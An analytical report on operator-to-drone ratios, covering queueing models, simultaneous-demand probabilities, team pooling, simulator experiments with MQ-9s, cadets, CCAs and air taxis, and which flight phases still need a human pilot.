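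Cummings and Mitchell estimated these delays in an experiment with 12 people, most of them military officers or cadets. Each supervised four simulated drones attacking air defences. In the busier sessions, including these delays lowered the estimated capacity by 36 to 67 percent, depending on the software that helped the operator. The drop was smallest with the most automated version, which armed and fired weapons unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds. Even with this version, operators sometimes failed to notice that a drone needed attention.

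Unnoticed problems caused more delay than queueing did. Operators struggled most with a display that highlighted upcoming busy periods and suggested changes to the schedule. They spent so long trying to perfect the schedule that they lost track of the drones. Only three people used each version of the software, so the percentages are rough, but the result is a warning that a tool meant to reduce workload can also take up attention.

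Adding all the waiting time to the interaction time is a rough method. While one drone is in a queue, its operator is helping another, so the same seconds can count as waiting for one and interaction for the other. The formula may therefore give too low a limit when queueing causes most of the delay. Double counting is less of a problem when a drone waits because its operator hasn't noticed that it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell present the result as an upper limit, not as a prediction of how many aircraft a particular person could handle.

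An operator may be able to manage more drones than is best for the mission, because an extra drone can add less than is lost through missed targets. *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* describes a model that penalizes fuel use, missed targets and delays caused by the operator. In a simulated mission with combat drones, performance was best with two to four per operator and became significantly worse beyond about five.

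### The operator as a queue

Cummings and Mitchell measured waiting times, but queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, can estimate them in advance. The operator is the server and the aircraft are the customers. If the times in the example are exponentially distributed, with averages of 240 seconds for neglect and 60 for interaction, the standard queueing formula gives an average wait of about 75 seconds per request with five aircraft and about 28 seconds with three. The 60-second wait used earlier is therefore not especially pessimistic for five aircraft, even if the operator notices every problem immediately.

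Saephan and Sadler (2025), in *A Queuing Theory Approach to Pilot-Controller Coordination for m:N Operations*, applied the method to civil air taxis. They took timings from simulator recordings of pilots talking to air traffic controllers on behalf of four or 12 aircraft. A typical exchange lasted about 14 seconds. They then simulated 1,000 half-hour sessions for each number of aircraft from four to 12, with one remote pilot making all the calls. The table gives averages for some of these fleet sizes.

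| Aircraft | Share of time the pilot is busy | Wait before a call starts | Longest queue in a session |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 28% | 6 seconds | 1.4 calls |
| 6 | 42% | 10 seconds | 2.1 calls |
| 8 | 55% | 17 seconds | 2.9 calls |
| 10 | 68% | 30 seconds | 3.9 calls |
| 12 | 80% | 56 seconds | 5.3 calls |

Tripling the number of aircraft from four to 12 makes the average wait almost ten times as long. A pilot who is busy 28 percent of the time usually clears one call before the next is due. At 80 percent, the pilot has little spare time, so a delay in handling one call tends to delay the next. The workload can therefore seem comfortable with eight aircraft and become difficult with only a few more.

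These results are optimistic because Saephan and Sadler assume that the pilot moves from one call to the next with no pause, which they acknowledge is unrealistic. With 12 aircraft, a call comes up about every 17 seconds and takes about 14 seconds to complete. If the pilot needed three and a half seconds to switch to the next aircraft, the queue would keep growing. Cummings and Mitchell also had trouble with switching time, because they could record when someone selected a drone but not when that person had understood its situation and was ready to act.

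The average load also doesn't show how long the pilot must work without a break. The longest unbroken run of calls lasted 59 seconds in one simulated session with four aircraft, and 11 and a half minutes in a session with 12. Some of the longest queues formed in sessions with the lightest average load, because the calls came in bunches with quiet periods in between. Someone who looked only at the average for such a session could decide that the pilot was able to handle another aircraft.

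The study covers only routine radio calls. A military operator may talk less to civilian controllers, but will have to watch video, discuss targets and respond to threats. The study's exact numbers of aircraft don't apply to that work, but waiting will still grow rapidly, because any busy operator who receives requests at irregular times will build up a queue.

### When several aircraft need help at once

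A simpler calculation shows how often an operator will have to choose which drone to help first. Let p be the share of time that each drone needs help, and suppose the drones need it independently of one another. With N drones, the chance that two or more need help at a given moment is:

1 − (1 − p)^N − Np(1 − p)^(N−1)

The two terms subtracted from 1 are the chance that no drone needs help and the chance that exactly one does. If each drone needs help 5 percent of the time, the chance that two or more need it at once is about 2 percent for five drones, 9 percent for ten and 26 percent for twenty. Over an eight-hour shift, that comes to 11 minutes of overlapping demands with five drones and more than two hours with twenty. The risk grows faster than the number of drones because any two drones can need help at the same time, and the number of possible pairs rises from 10 with five drones to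 190 with twenty.

The weak point of this calculation is the assumption that drones run into trouble independently. Jamming can cut the links to a whole group at once, and a storm can force every aircraft in an area to change its route. Drones that run the same software can all have the same fault in the same conditions, even hundreds of kilometres apart. The mission can have a similar effect, because one enemy formation may give every drone something to report at the same moment.

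Suppose that jamming affects all five drones at once for 1 percent of the time, in addition to their usual problems. The chance that two or more need help rises only from about 2 percent to 3 percent, but the chance that all five do rises from about one in three million to one in a hundred. If each needs 60 seconds of help, the last one waits four minutes. The operator may also be unable to help any of them until the jamming stops.

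A planner therefore needs to know how often drones have trouble at the same time, as well as how often each one has trouble. Test flights in good weather with working radios may measure the rate for each drone quite well but reveal almost nothing about how often troubles coincide. Spreading drones over a wider area reduces the risk from a single storm, but not from a shared software fault. Staggering their tasks, as Lasar's Group can with its bombers, may make overlaps rarer than the formula predicts.

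### Sharing aircraft among a team

An m:N team can handle random demand better than the same operators working separately, because an operator who is free can help when another is busy. Take two operators and ten drones, each of which needs help 5 percent of the time. If each operator has five drones, the chance that at least one operator has two or more drones needing help at once is 4.5 percent. If the operators share all ten, a drone has to wait only when three or more need help at once, which has a 1.2 percent chance. With four operators and 20 drones, sharing lowers the chance that a drone has to wait from 8.7 percent to 0.3 percent.

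*Shared UAV enterprise operator pooling framework (SUAVE)* (Bush, 2015) applied this kind of queueing analysis to the US Air Force. Pooling operators is attractive because it may allow more drones per operator without any improvement in the drones.

But the arithmetic assumes that any operator can take over any drone instantly. In practice, the new operator has to find out where the drone is, what it was doing and what has gone wrong. If every request for help involved a handover, and handovers doubled the time each drone needed, the chance that a drone in the ten-drone pool would have to wait would rise to 7 percent, compared with 4.5 percent for two operators working separately on drones they already know. Pooling works best when handovers are quick or when operators usually keep their own drones and ask for help only when overloaded.

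NASA's Langley Research Center has planned its procedures for small civil drones along those lines. According to Aptima's *m:N Working Group Meeting Summary* (2025), operators would hand over "unhealthy" aircraft so that one person could concentrate on the problem. They would also have to judge whether there was time for a handover and whether the task needed sustained attention. A drone with a slowly failing battery might be a good candidate for handover, but if a drone is seconds from a collision, it would probably be safer for the current operator to act.

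Adding people can also create doubt about who is responsible. An official from Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, told the same meeting that some drone operations had become confused after going from one operator to two without clearly defined roles. Each operator might assume that the other was dealing with a warning, or both might send commands to the same aircraft. In military teams, an enemy could also try to take part in the handover. A US Army official said that handovers required checks on whether the person was allowed to control the aircraft and whether the system had been compromised. These checks take time, which the simple pooling calculation leaves out.

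Pooling helps little when one problem affects many drones at once. If jamming affects all ten drones, two operators still have five each to deal with, as they would without pooling. A larger team helps only if some of its members have drones outside the jammed area.

### Counting interventions instead of aircraft

A NASA-sponsored working group has moved away from looking for one ideal ratio of operators to drones. The group brings together government, industry and academic researchers, mainly to help civil operators fly several drones at once. Formerly the m:N Working Group, it is now called the Routine Autonomous Multi-Aircraft Operations Working Group (Military & Aerospace Electronics, *NASA Ames meeting to shape framework for routine autonomous multi-aircraft operations*, 2026). According to Saephan and Sadler, the group suggests that workload depends on the number of exceptions that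 need a human rather than on the number of aircraft.

A hypothetical delivery fleet shows why this makes sense. Suppose each aircraft needs a person once every 20 flight hours, for three minutes. One hundred such aircraft would keep an operator busy 25 percent of the time, the same as five aircraft that each need help 5 percent of the time. The chance that two or more need help at once is also almost the same, at 2.6 percent for the hundred and 2.3 percent for the five. But a shared failure could leave the operator with 100 aircraft in trouble instead of five. A low intervention rate can justify assigning many aircraft to one operator only if shared failures are very rare or the aircraft can handle them without help.

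The working group's Interventions and Exceptions subgroup is developing models of when and how people need to step in. Unmanned Airspace's *How many drones/pilotless eVTOLs can a single operator manage?* explains that the models would run a scenario thousands of times to find how an operation could become unsafe. A company could then test its plans before applying to the US Federal Aviation Administration for certification. By July 2025 the subgroup had begun drafting a paper on its work, and in February 2026 it was still developing the methods.

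Repeated simulation is better than a single formula at finding bad combinations, such as a radio failure during a busy arrival. It can also include handovers, changing traffic and different levels of operator skill. But the results depend on the failure rates the modellers choose, and a few thousand runs cannot prove that something is extremely rare. Even if the simulation is realistic, after 3,000 runs without an accident the modellers could be 95 percent confident only that accidents happen in fewer than about one run in 1,000. If each run represents one flight, a fleet that makes 1,000 flights a day could still have up to about one accident a day.

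Samantha Emerson, who leads the supporting work at the research company Aptima, says a safe ratio also depends on the traffic, the size of the area and the operator's role. Aptima's summary of a meeting includes some early evidence that the number of aircraft isn't all that matters. Researchers from Oregon State University found no major change in workload when pilots at the delivery company Wing supervised different numbers of drones. But Wing's drones are highly automated and follow similar delivery routes. At the same meeting, the US Army described operators who have to deal with jamming, unreliable status updates and other duties. An army could learn very little from Wing's intervention rate about its own drones under those conditions.

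### Boredom and fatigue

These calculations don't account for the risk that an operator with too little to do may stop paying attention. Saephan and Sadler cite earlier research in which performance declined when operators were busy for less than 40 percent of the time. In the example where each drone needs help 5 percent of the time, five drones keep the operator busy for only 25 percent. Reaching 40 percent would take eight drones, but the chance that two or more needed help at once would then rise from about 2 percent to 6 percent. Other work could fill the time instead, as long as the operator could drop it immediately. Saephan and Sadler caution that the best workload may differ between kinds of operation, so neither 40 nor 70 percent is a firm boundary.

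The models also don't account for fatigue during a shift. A tired operator may take longer to notice and solve a problem. If fatigue lengthened each interaction in the original example from 60 seconds to 80, the limit would fall from five aircraft to four. If a squadron had set its ratio by testing rested operators, each tired operator would then have one drone too many for the rest of the shift.

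## What have experiments found about operators with several aircraft?

In experiments, one person could usually keep three to five drones clear of other traffic. As the number of drones grew, operators used each one less efficiently and found the work much harder. Almost all of this evidence comes from simulators. The amount of manual work also differed between experiments, so a limit found in one may not hold at another control station.

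### One, three and five aircraft

The closest test of the military case is a NASA simulation published in 2019. In *A Detect and Avoid System in the Context of Multiple-Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, Monk, Rorie and colleagues asked active-duty drone pilots with mostly military experience to control one, three and five simulated MQ-9s in busy civil airspace over California. Each pilot flew one 40-minute session with each number of aircraft. The pilots sent the aircraft to circle over areas of interest for four or five minutes at a time, carried out two urgent camera tasks, answered chat messages and told air traffic control about changes of course.

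The pilots also used a detect and avoid display to keep their aircraft "well clear" of others, meaning separated by a set margin of distance and time. Each session included six conflicts that would break this margin unless the pilot acted. A caution alert gave about 55 seconds' notice and a warning alert about 25. Pilots heard the alerts for all their aircraft, but had to select the threatened one to see its full traffic picture and steer it away.

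*Multi-UAS HITL* (Rorie, Monk and colleagues, 2018), a slide presentation on the same experiment, adds chat delays for ten of the pilots. It also reports scores from the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire about how demanding the work felt. The table combines both sets of results.

| Average result | One aircraft | Three aircraft | Five aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losses of well clear | 0 of 86 conflicts | 1 of 90 | 2 of 89 |
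| Response to any traffic alert | 12 seconds | 15 seconds | 15 seconds |
| Response to a warning alert | 9 seconds | 10 seconds | 11 seconds |
| Time off course after avoiding traffic | 46 seconds | 60 seconds | 70 seconds |
| Extra time circling after a task was over | 16 seconds | 76 seconds | 214 seconds |
| Missions completed | 2.9 | 9.3 | 12.7 |
| Reply to a chat message | 44 seconds | 69 seconds | 81 seconds |
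| Workload score | 32 | 66 | 76 |

The number of aircraft had little effect on how fast pilots reacted to a single threat. They took about 12 seconds if they had already selected the threatened aircraft, and two or three seconds more if they had to switch to it. When two of their aircraft were threatened at once, pilots dealt with the selected one in about 17 seconds but took 28 to 30 seconds to move the other, which was more than half of the notice that a caution alert gave. Some didn't notice the other conflict until the alert became a warning. The queueing calculations predict that this kind of overlap will cause most of the delay.

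Of the three losses of well clear, only one happened because a pilot, who had five aircraft, responded too late. In the other two, the pilot turned the aircraft back towards its route too soon. More often, pilots turned back too late. They switched to another aircraft during the avoidance manoeuvre, and no sound signalled the end of the conflict, so they had to remember to turn the first one back.

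Monk and colleagues conclude that the display worked remarkably well with several aircraft, and the low number of losses supports that conclusion. But three losses are too few to compare the ratios. If each conflict counts as an independent trial, two losses in 89 are consistent with a true rate of about 0.3 to 8 percent.

Pilots completed the most missions with five aircraft, but the second and third aircraft each added about 3.2 missions, while the fourth and fifth each added only about 1.7. Pilots moved the aircraft on within 30 seconds of the assigned time on 87 percent of missions with one aircraft, but on only 25 percent with five. With five, they left the aircraft circling for at least two minutes too long on 45 percent of missions. A commander with spare aircraft might accept that waste, but one who is short of aircraft might prefer three aircraft per pilot.

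The pilots said three aircraft was about the most they could comfortably manage. One called five aircraft "definitely the workload max" and recommended two-hour duty periods because the work was exhausting. An eight-hour shift would then need several pilots taking turns, which would cancel some of the reduction in staff.

### The pilot left out of the results

The paper gives the number of participants as 16 in the abstract and 15 in the description of the method. Sixteen pilots flew, but Rorie and colleagues removed one because of extremely slow responses and an unusually high rate of lost separation. The performance results therefore cover 15 pilots. This matches the count of conflicts, since 15 pilots with six conflicts each would face 90, the number recorded with three aircraft. The questionnaire seems to include all 16, because an average rating of 4.188 out of 5 is possible with 16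 whole-number answers but not with 15.

Researchers often remove an outlier to learn how a typical pilot performs. Removing one is harder to justify in a safety estimate, because the pilots most likely to lose separation matter most. A squadron would need to identify such pilots and give them more training or fewer aircraft, and the published loss rates show what might happen if it had already done so.

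### Cadets with three and five drones

Nelson, Lefebvre and Andre (2004), in *Managing Multiple Uninhabited Aerial Vehicles*, compared supervising three drones with supervising five in an experiment at the US Air Force Academy. The participants were 24 cadets aged 18 to 22. They trained until they could do every task perfectly, then each completed one eight-minute trial with three drones and one with five. The drones followed their routes automatically. The cadets identified unknown aircraft, accepted or rejected new routes, picked out enemy tanks in photographs, responded to a status light and counted symbols on the map.

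The cadets in Nelson and colleagues' experiment found 92 percent of the tanks with either three or five drones, but they did worse on most other tasks with five. They took 40 percent longer to respond to unknown aircraft (11.9 seconds instead of 8.5) and 26 percent longer to judge a new route. They dealt correctly with 71 percent of the status light events, down from 91 percent, and made two to three times as many errors when recalling the symbols.

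The delay in judging routes is relevant to separation because cadets were partly responsible for keeping their own aircraft apart. They had to reject any route that passed through a threat area or crossed another drone's route. An extra 1.6 seconds would rarely matter for a route that the drone will fly ten minutes later, but it could matter if two drones are already converging.

Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that the cadets worked in a quiet room and that nothing went wrong with the drones. They suspect that a fire or a missile hit might reduce the number of drones an operator can manage to two or three. In an earlier experiment with the same simulator, going from two drones to four did not by itself significantly affect performance, so performance may worsen sharply only once the operator is fairly busy.

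### How much the software should do

The US Air Force Research Laboratory spent more effort on designing the automation than on finding a maximum number of drones. *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles* (Ruff and Calhoun, 2013) summarises experiments from 2008 to 2013. One experiment compared supervising one simulated drone with supervising three, using three levels of automation to plan routes. Although automation can save operators the work of drawing routes, they took longest with the most automation because they spent time checking its suggestions, which were sometimes wrong.

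Other experiments automated two linked tasks, assigning jobs to drones and then changing their routes. Operators did better when both tasks had a similar level of automation. When one task was highly automated and the other mostly manual, operators sometimes made mode errors, meaning they acted as if the software was in a different setting from its actual one. If a force adds automation one function at a time, each upgrade could therefore make the whole system harder to follow, even if the new function works well.

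A better display helped more consistently. The laboratory tested a timeline that showed the status and upcoming tasks of four vehicles in one window. Average performance improved on all 12 types of task, and the improvement was statistically significant on eight. Performance improved even on tasks that did not use the timeline, probably because operators had more attention left for them. This supports Olsen and Goodrich's suspicion that the effort of understanding each robot's situation again mainly limits fan-out.

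### Civil tests in 2026

The magazine Aerospace America reports that, in work presented in January 2026, researchers from NASA's Langley Research Center and the Florida Institute of Technology flew five small drones at once, with each supervisor monitoring only one. They then ran simulations of people monitoring several aircraft and asked for feedback on the displays. People have since cited the work as evidence for a limit of four aircraft, but it is weaker evidence than those citations suggest.

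In the passages that Aerospace America quotes, the researchers discuss static mock-ups of a display for four vehicles and one for ten. Operators expected ten to spread their attention too thinly, and the researchers believed that going from four to ten would "fundamentally change the task" and probably require a new interface. The claim that more than four would be problematic comes from Virginia Stouffer, a consultant who attended the presentation. She may have summarised the talk accurately, but opinions about mock-ups cannot establish how many vehicles an operator can safely supervise. Michael Politowicz, one of the researchers, said the number depended on what the operator had to do.

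By July, the idea of a limit of four was part of the background to a simulation by NASA and Wisk, a Boeing subsidiary developing a four-passenger air taxi with no pilot on board. One Wisk supervisor on the ground managed three simulated aircraft on fixed routes between two airfields about 65 kilometres apart. NASA provided the air traffic controllers, who used existing procedures while also handling conventional traffic. Brinkmann, also writing in Aerospace America, reports that the four days of tests included missed approaches, diversions and more than one emergency at a time.

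Wisk said the tests showed that one person could safely manage three aircraft. Ryan (2026), in *Wisk, NASA Test Single Ground Operator for Three Autonomous Aircraft*, reports that researchers measured radio response times, task delays, situational awareness and workload, but gives no scores. Wisk would not tell Brinkmann how many flights it had simulated. The company also has a commercial interest in the result, since AIN (2026) reports that it considers a 1:3 ratio essential to making air taxis affordable. The test is valuable because it included realistic controllers and simultaneous emergencies, but outsiders can't check the safety claim until Wisk or NASA publishes the results.

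### Fighter pilots with drone wingmen

*Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust* (Scielzo and Lin, 2025) tested 14 military pilots and 14 people with little or no flying experience in an F-16 simulator. Each had to destroy enemy air defences with the help of four CCAs, which they controlled from a tablet mounted in the cockpit. They flew four missions of up to 15 minutes.

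The software combined the drones' sensor readings into a score for how likely each of five radar signals was to be a real target. Some of the scores were deliberately wrong. Participants could check the readings from each drone, but they still identified targets less accurately in missions where most of the scores were misleading. This illustrates a problem with Lieutenant General Cropsey's call for simple interfaces. A single score keeps the pilot from being overloaded with data, but the pilot needs that data to discover when the score is wrong.

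Extra work affected performance less than expected. In half of the missions, fishing boats turned hostile and participants had to fly around them, but Scielzo and Lin found no consistent fall in performance. They suggest that avoiding the boats may not have been demanding enough. The result does not show that a fighter pilot with four drones has attention to spare.

Another experiment, with 13 fighter pilots, tested whether a bad experience with one drone makes pilots distrust the others, which could lead a pilot to check the whole group after one fault. The researchers found no sign of such distrust, according to PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics*, but one of them, Lyons, said the result needed replication.

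Air Force researchers later used the same simulator for missions of 60 to 90 minutes, in which each pilot flew a fighter and supervised four CCAs. Early results from seven pilots showed no clear difference in workload between supervising four similar drones and supervising four with different weapons and roles. That is encouraging for a force that wants to mix cheap and expensive drones, but the sample is very small.

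None of these experiments varied the number of drones per pilot, so they show that pilots can complete some simulated missions with four CCAs, but not whether they would perform better with two or much worse with eight. Naval Aviation News (2026) reports that F-35 pilots used touch-screen tablets to control several CCAs in a US Navy simulator, but this was a demonstration of tactics without published measures of workload or error. The secret tests behind Major General Kunkel's optimism may have compared different numbers of drones per pilot.

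### When reliable software makes a rare mistake

People check software less carefully when it has been right for a long time. Ruff and Calhoun describe an experiment in which operators with highly automated route planning missed an error that followed a series of correct routes. When operators did more of the planning themselves, the software's reliability affected their performance less. This is probably because they had to look at the route anyway, while operators with more automation only had to approve it.

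Scielzo and Lin similarly found that early recommendations set the level of trust for the rest of the mission, and that a change in accuracy partway through did not significantly alter it. In one mission, the first three recommendations were correct and the last two were wrong. Participants learned after each decision whether they had been right, so they had a better chance to adjust than a pilot in combat, who might never find out that a destroyed target was a decoy.

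Experiments of this kind still make errors much more common than they would be in a mature system. If a route planner makes one bad suggestion in 500 and an operator reviews 60 per shift, the operator would see an error about once every eight shifts. An experiment that lasts an afternoon can show how people respond to a mistake after ten or twenty correct suggestions, but not after several hundred.

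More reliable software can still make the whole system safer, even if the operator catches a smaller share of its errors. If one suggestion in 100 is bad and the operator catches 90 percent of the errors, one in 1,000 gets through. If only one in 1,000 is bad and the operator catches half, one in 2,000 gets through. The system becomes less safe only if the share of errors the operator misses rises by a larger factor than the software's error rate falls. But a developer can't assume an operator will catch 90 percent of rare errors just because test subjects caught 90 percent of common ones.

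### Too little to do

Military & Aerospace Electronics reports that the NASA working group on multi-aircraft operations wants to avoid underload as well as overload. The experiments comparing numbers of drones provide little evidence about underload because they kept people busy. NASA's drone pilots faced a traffic conflict about every seven minutes. If real aircraft each met one every 50 flight hours, an operator with five aircraft would see one every ten hours, so many shifts would pass without any.

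Instead of adding drones, the Air Force Research Laboratory tried changing the amount of automation. Its software took over more of the image analysis when an operator's performance fell and gave work back when performance recovered. Operators did better with this than with a fixed level of automation. In the first version, automation tended to stay high because people performed well with the software's help and so rarely met the conditions for getting work back. The researchers then made it easier for the software to return work.

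It is unclear why this helped. In a later experiment with 24 people, performance was not significantly different when the level of automation changed on a timer instead of in response to the operator. Any change in level may help by drawing attention back to the task. When the laboratory let operators choose the level themselves, they became slightly better at spotting changes elsewhere on the display but took slightly longer to analyse images, because choosing a level was an extra task.

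None of this evidence shows how an operator would perform in the seventh hour of a quiet night shift. A useful test would last a full shift, include one or two unexpected problems and compare response times at the beginning and end. It would be slow and expensive because each participant would produce only a few measurements. That may explain why researchers prefer short, busy sessions. As a result, underload, or having too little to do, is one of the least tested parts of the case for giving each operator more aircraft.

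### Why the results differ

The experiments used different people, tasks and amounts of automation. The table compares the tests for which enough detail is available.

| Experiment | Participants | Aircraft per person | Session | Work left to the person | Problems introduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monk and colleagues | 15 drone pilots in the performance results | 1, 3 and 5 | 40 minutes | Setting routes, timing tasks, avoiding traffic, using a camera | Six traffic conflicts |
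| Nelson and colleagues | 24 cadets | 3 and 5 | 8 minutes | Approving routes, finding targets, identifying aircraft | No aircraft faults |
| Scielzo and Lin | 14 pilots and 14 novices | 4, plus an F-16 | Up to 15 minutes | Flying, choosing targets, directing drones | Wrong recommendations, hostile boats |
| NASA and Wisk | Wisk supervisors | 3 | Four days of tests | Supervising flights, talking to controllers | Emergencies, sometimes overlapping |

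Automation explains much of the difference. In the NASA drone experiment, pilots had to set up each circling pattern, start a stopwatch and send the aircraft onward when time was up. Wing's delivery drones do most of this kind of work themselves, which may be why the number being supervised made no major difference to workload.

Faults, traffic and side tasks also add to the operator's work, and a side task can be harmless until it coincides with an emergency. A researcher could therefore find a limit of three aircraft or ten with the same control station by changing the test scenario.

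The result can also depend on the measure. In the NASA experiment, five aircraft looked almost as manageable as one when judged by losses of well clear, but much worse when judged by time wasted over targets. Self-reported workload is not a reliable substitute for performance either, because operators who feel comfortable with four drones may still be missing things. *Cognitive reinforcement for aircrew coordination with autonomous collaborative platforms in next-generation fighters*, an experiment on training, found that perceived workload fell by similar amounts in both groups and did not match the gains in performance.

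### From the simulator to combat

The small samples seriously weaken claims about safety. Suppose a higher ratio doubled the rate at which pilots lost well clear, from 1 percent of conflicts to 2 percent. Researchers would need about 2,300 conflicts at each ratio to have an 80 percent chance of detecting this by the usual statistical standard. At six conflicts per session, that is almost 400 sessions, while the NASA results cover 15 at each ratio. An experiment of that size can reveal a large drop in performance, but it could easily miss a smaller one that would matter over thousands of flights.

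Computer models can run thousands of encounters cheaply, but the results are reliable only if the models represent the operator realistically. *Modeling Operator Performance through Task-Oriented Machine Learning* (Vandrovec, Lutz and colleagues, 2017) explains that early simulations of the US Navy's MQ-4C Triton, a large surveillance drone, overestimated safety because they used rules for what an operator should do in each situation. The Navy then built a more realistic model from recordings of people in simulated encounters, but one set of trials produced only seven near misses to learn from. The Triton work did not test multi-aircraft control, which would require even more data on operators dealing with several problems at once.

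The scripts also left out some of the most dangerous situations. NASA's pilots never had a traffic conflict during an urgent camera task. On a real mission, one aircraft could meet traffic while the pilot was studying a target with another. This might be rare, but a safety test has to include it, because an accident is most likely when the pilot is too busy to look for traffic.

In combat, an enemy can deliberately create those conditions. Jamming can disrupt several drones together, decoys can distract the operator, and an attack may begin when the operator is already busy. Scielzo and Lin's experiment included air defences and decoys, but it followed a prepared script and the participants were in no danger.

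Simulators can also make operators look worse than they would be in service. NASA made its sessions busy to find where performance would break down, and many real surveillance flights are much quieter. Its pilots also had only a short time to learn the control station, while a squadron could train for months. So the results may understate how well operators would do in routine surveillance, and overstate how well they would do in combat.

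### Whether newer autonomy changes the limit

Supporters of higher ratios can argue that these experiments tested old software and that newer drones need far less attention, and the NASA results partly support them. Monk and colleagues say that automating the circling tasks would have avoided the extra time over targets, the clearest problem with flying five aircraft. The pilots wanted to enter routes and circling times in advance, and about 70 percent of them would have been comfortable with automatic avoidance when a threat required immediate action.

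Better controls could also save time. The Air Force Research Laboratory tested drawing a drone's future path with a joystick and throttle. Operators could typically set a complex path in less than a minute, and the researchers estimated that this would take 90 percent less attention than flying the drone by hand. That estimate covers only one task and leaves out the time operators need to check whether the path is still safe, respond to faults and remember what the other drones are doing.

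The reply is therefore strongest for routine work and weaker for failures that affect several drones at once. It is also weaker for rare emergencies, which may take an operator just as long to understand however well the drone flies the rest of the time.

To justify a higher ratio of drones to operators, a developer would need to show how often each drone needs a person, how long each intervention takes and how often several drones need help at once. These figures should come from ordinary operations as well as demonstrations, and include failed attempts. The developer should then test the same operators with the same software at several ratios, starting with one aircraft, so that any change in performance can be attributed to the number of drones. Some tests should last a full shift and include unannounced failures, jamming and an opposing team that chooses when to attack. The results should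 include the slowest operators, because a squadron's safety depends on everyone who operates its drones.

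## Which parts of a flight still need a pilot?

On current military drones, takeoff, landing, attacks and emergencies still need a person's full attention, even when software does the flying. One operator can most easily supervise several aircraft during transit and routine surveillance, which make up most of a long flight. Sharing an operator during those phases could therefore save a lot of work. The hard parts are moving each aircraft into and out of shared supervision, and supervising the others when one has a problem.

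### From taxi to landing

An MQ-9 pilot normally steers the aircraft along the taxiway by hand, using video from a camera in its nose. Anduril's YFQ-44A, one of the two CCA prototypes, taxis by itself once an operator starts it. One operator could start several, one after another, but someone still has to watch each one move because a drone that takes a wrong turn can block the airfield or hit another aircraft.

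Takeoff has traditionally needed a pilot near the runway because satellite links delay the pilot's commands and the video from the aircraft. A signal relayed by a geostationary satellite takes about a quarter of a second to reach the aircraft, and the video showing the result takes as long to come back. Processing adds more delay. Half a second hardly matters at 20,000 feet, but it makes a swerve on the runway difficult to correct.

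The MQ-9's Automatic Takeoff and Landing Capability avoids this problem by making the quick corrections on board, while a pilot starts each takeoff or landing and monitors it. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that in July 2023, student operators in New Mexico used it to launch, fly and land two MQ-9s in North Dakota entirely by satellite. The Air Force can therefore send fewer people and less equipment to the airfield, but it still needs a pilot for each takeoff.

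That pilot also has to set the controls correctly before the aircraft returns to manual control. After starting an automatic takeoff in Africa, an MQ-9A pilot whose crew had only one aircraft to fly left the throttle below the 100 percent the checklist required. Thrust fell when the aircraft changed to manual control, and the pilot added power too late, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Pilot error leads to MQ-9A crash*. Investigators recreated the flight in a simulator and found that the right response within 18 seconds would probably have saved the aircraft. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pilot Errors Led to $25 Million Loss of MQ-9 Drone in Africa* reports that the pilot made an emergency radio call when he or she should have been working out what was wrong.

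During the climb, the launch crew checks that the aircraft is working properly and hands it to the mission crew. The Air Force also requires two people for low flight and handovers, so a lone operator cannot take several MQ-9s through this phase.

In transit, the autopilot follows the route while the operator talks to air traffic controllers, watches the fuel and weather, and avoids other traffic if no onboard system does so. This workload is usually light enough for one operator to handle more than one aircraft. General Atomics' *Multi-Mission Controller (MMC)* describes software that lets one user fly several aircraft in transit and on routine surveillance. When one of them gets a strike mission or a fast-changing surveillance task, the user hands it to a full crew and takes it back afterwards. General Atomics makes the MQ-9 and would benefit from claiming that one person could do more,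 so this limit is fairly good evidence that attacks still need a dedicated crew.

An MQ-9 can circle over the task area by itself, but someone has to point the camera and interpret the picture. One operator might manage this for three aircraft watching three buildings, but probably not for three following cars through a town. An attack occupies a whole MQ-9 crew, and a person has to consent to the weapon's release.

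The return flight is like the transit until the aircraft begin to converge on the same airfield. An automatic landing system can then fly each approach while the crew watches for a reason to order a go-around. A runway usually handles one landing at a time, so one crew could bring in three aircraft in sequence. If each landing took 15 minutes of the crew's attention, the third aircraft would have to circle for half an hour. It would also need enough fuel to reach another airfield if one of the first two blocked the runway.

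The table summarises the phases. Its last column is an inference from tests, product descriptions and accidents, not an official rule.

| Phase | What automation can do | What a person does | Can one person cover several aircraft? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | YFQ-44A taxis itself | Steers an MQ-9, or starts and watches a YFQ-44A | One moving at a time |
| Takeoff | Flies the takeoff | Sets the controls, starts the takeoff, responds to faults | One at a time |
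| Climb | Holds course and speed | Checks the aircraft and hands it over | Only if handovers are staggered |
| Transit | Follows the route | Talks to controllers, watches fuel, weather and traffic | Yes |
| Task area | Circles, or on a CCA carries out broad orders | Directs sensors and interprets what they show | Yes for routine watching, rarely for fast-changing tasks |
| Weapon release | Helps to aim and guide the weapon | Consents to the release | One attack at a time |
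| Return | Follows the route | Arranges the order of arrival and hands aircraft back | Yes, until the descent |
| Landing | Flies the approach and touchdown | Orders a go-around if necessary | One at a time, while the others circle |

### Three Reapers under one crew

The US special operations demonstration of 6 December 2023 closely followed this pattern. The crew was a pilot and a sensor operator from the 27th Special Operations Wing at Cannon Air Force Base in New Mexico. They used a new control system, the Air Force Special Operations Command Remotely Piloted Aircraft Control Suite (ARCS).

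Crews launched the three MQ-9s from ordinary control stations. According to General Atomics (2024), they then handed control to a single ARCS workstation. For about 30 minutes, the workstation's crew moved the aircraft's circling patterns, made them climb and descend, and operated their cameras and other sensors as on a typical surveillance mission. The crew then returned control of each aircraft to its own station, and all three landed automatically by satellite link.

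The demonstration showed that one workstation could take control of three aircraft, send them basic commands and hand them back. This was useful progress because a squadron can share a crew only if its equipment can transfer control of the aircraft. Major Lindsay Scott, who ran autonomy development at the command, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that operators were using the system for the first time and they had met "many" of their objectives.

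The demonstration was much weaker evidence that one crew could supervise three MQ-9s on a real mission. Half an hour is too short to test fatigue, and the published objectives did not include an attack, an engine failure or a traffic conflict. The crew also had three ordinary stations to hand the aircraft back to. If each station had its usual two people, eight people, including the crew, took part in controlling three aircraft. It is unclear whether the people at those stations stayed ready to step in while the crew had all three aircraft.

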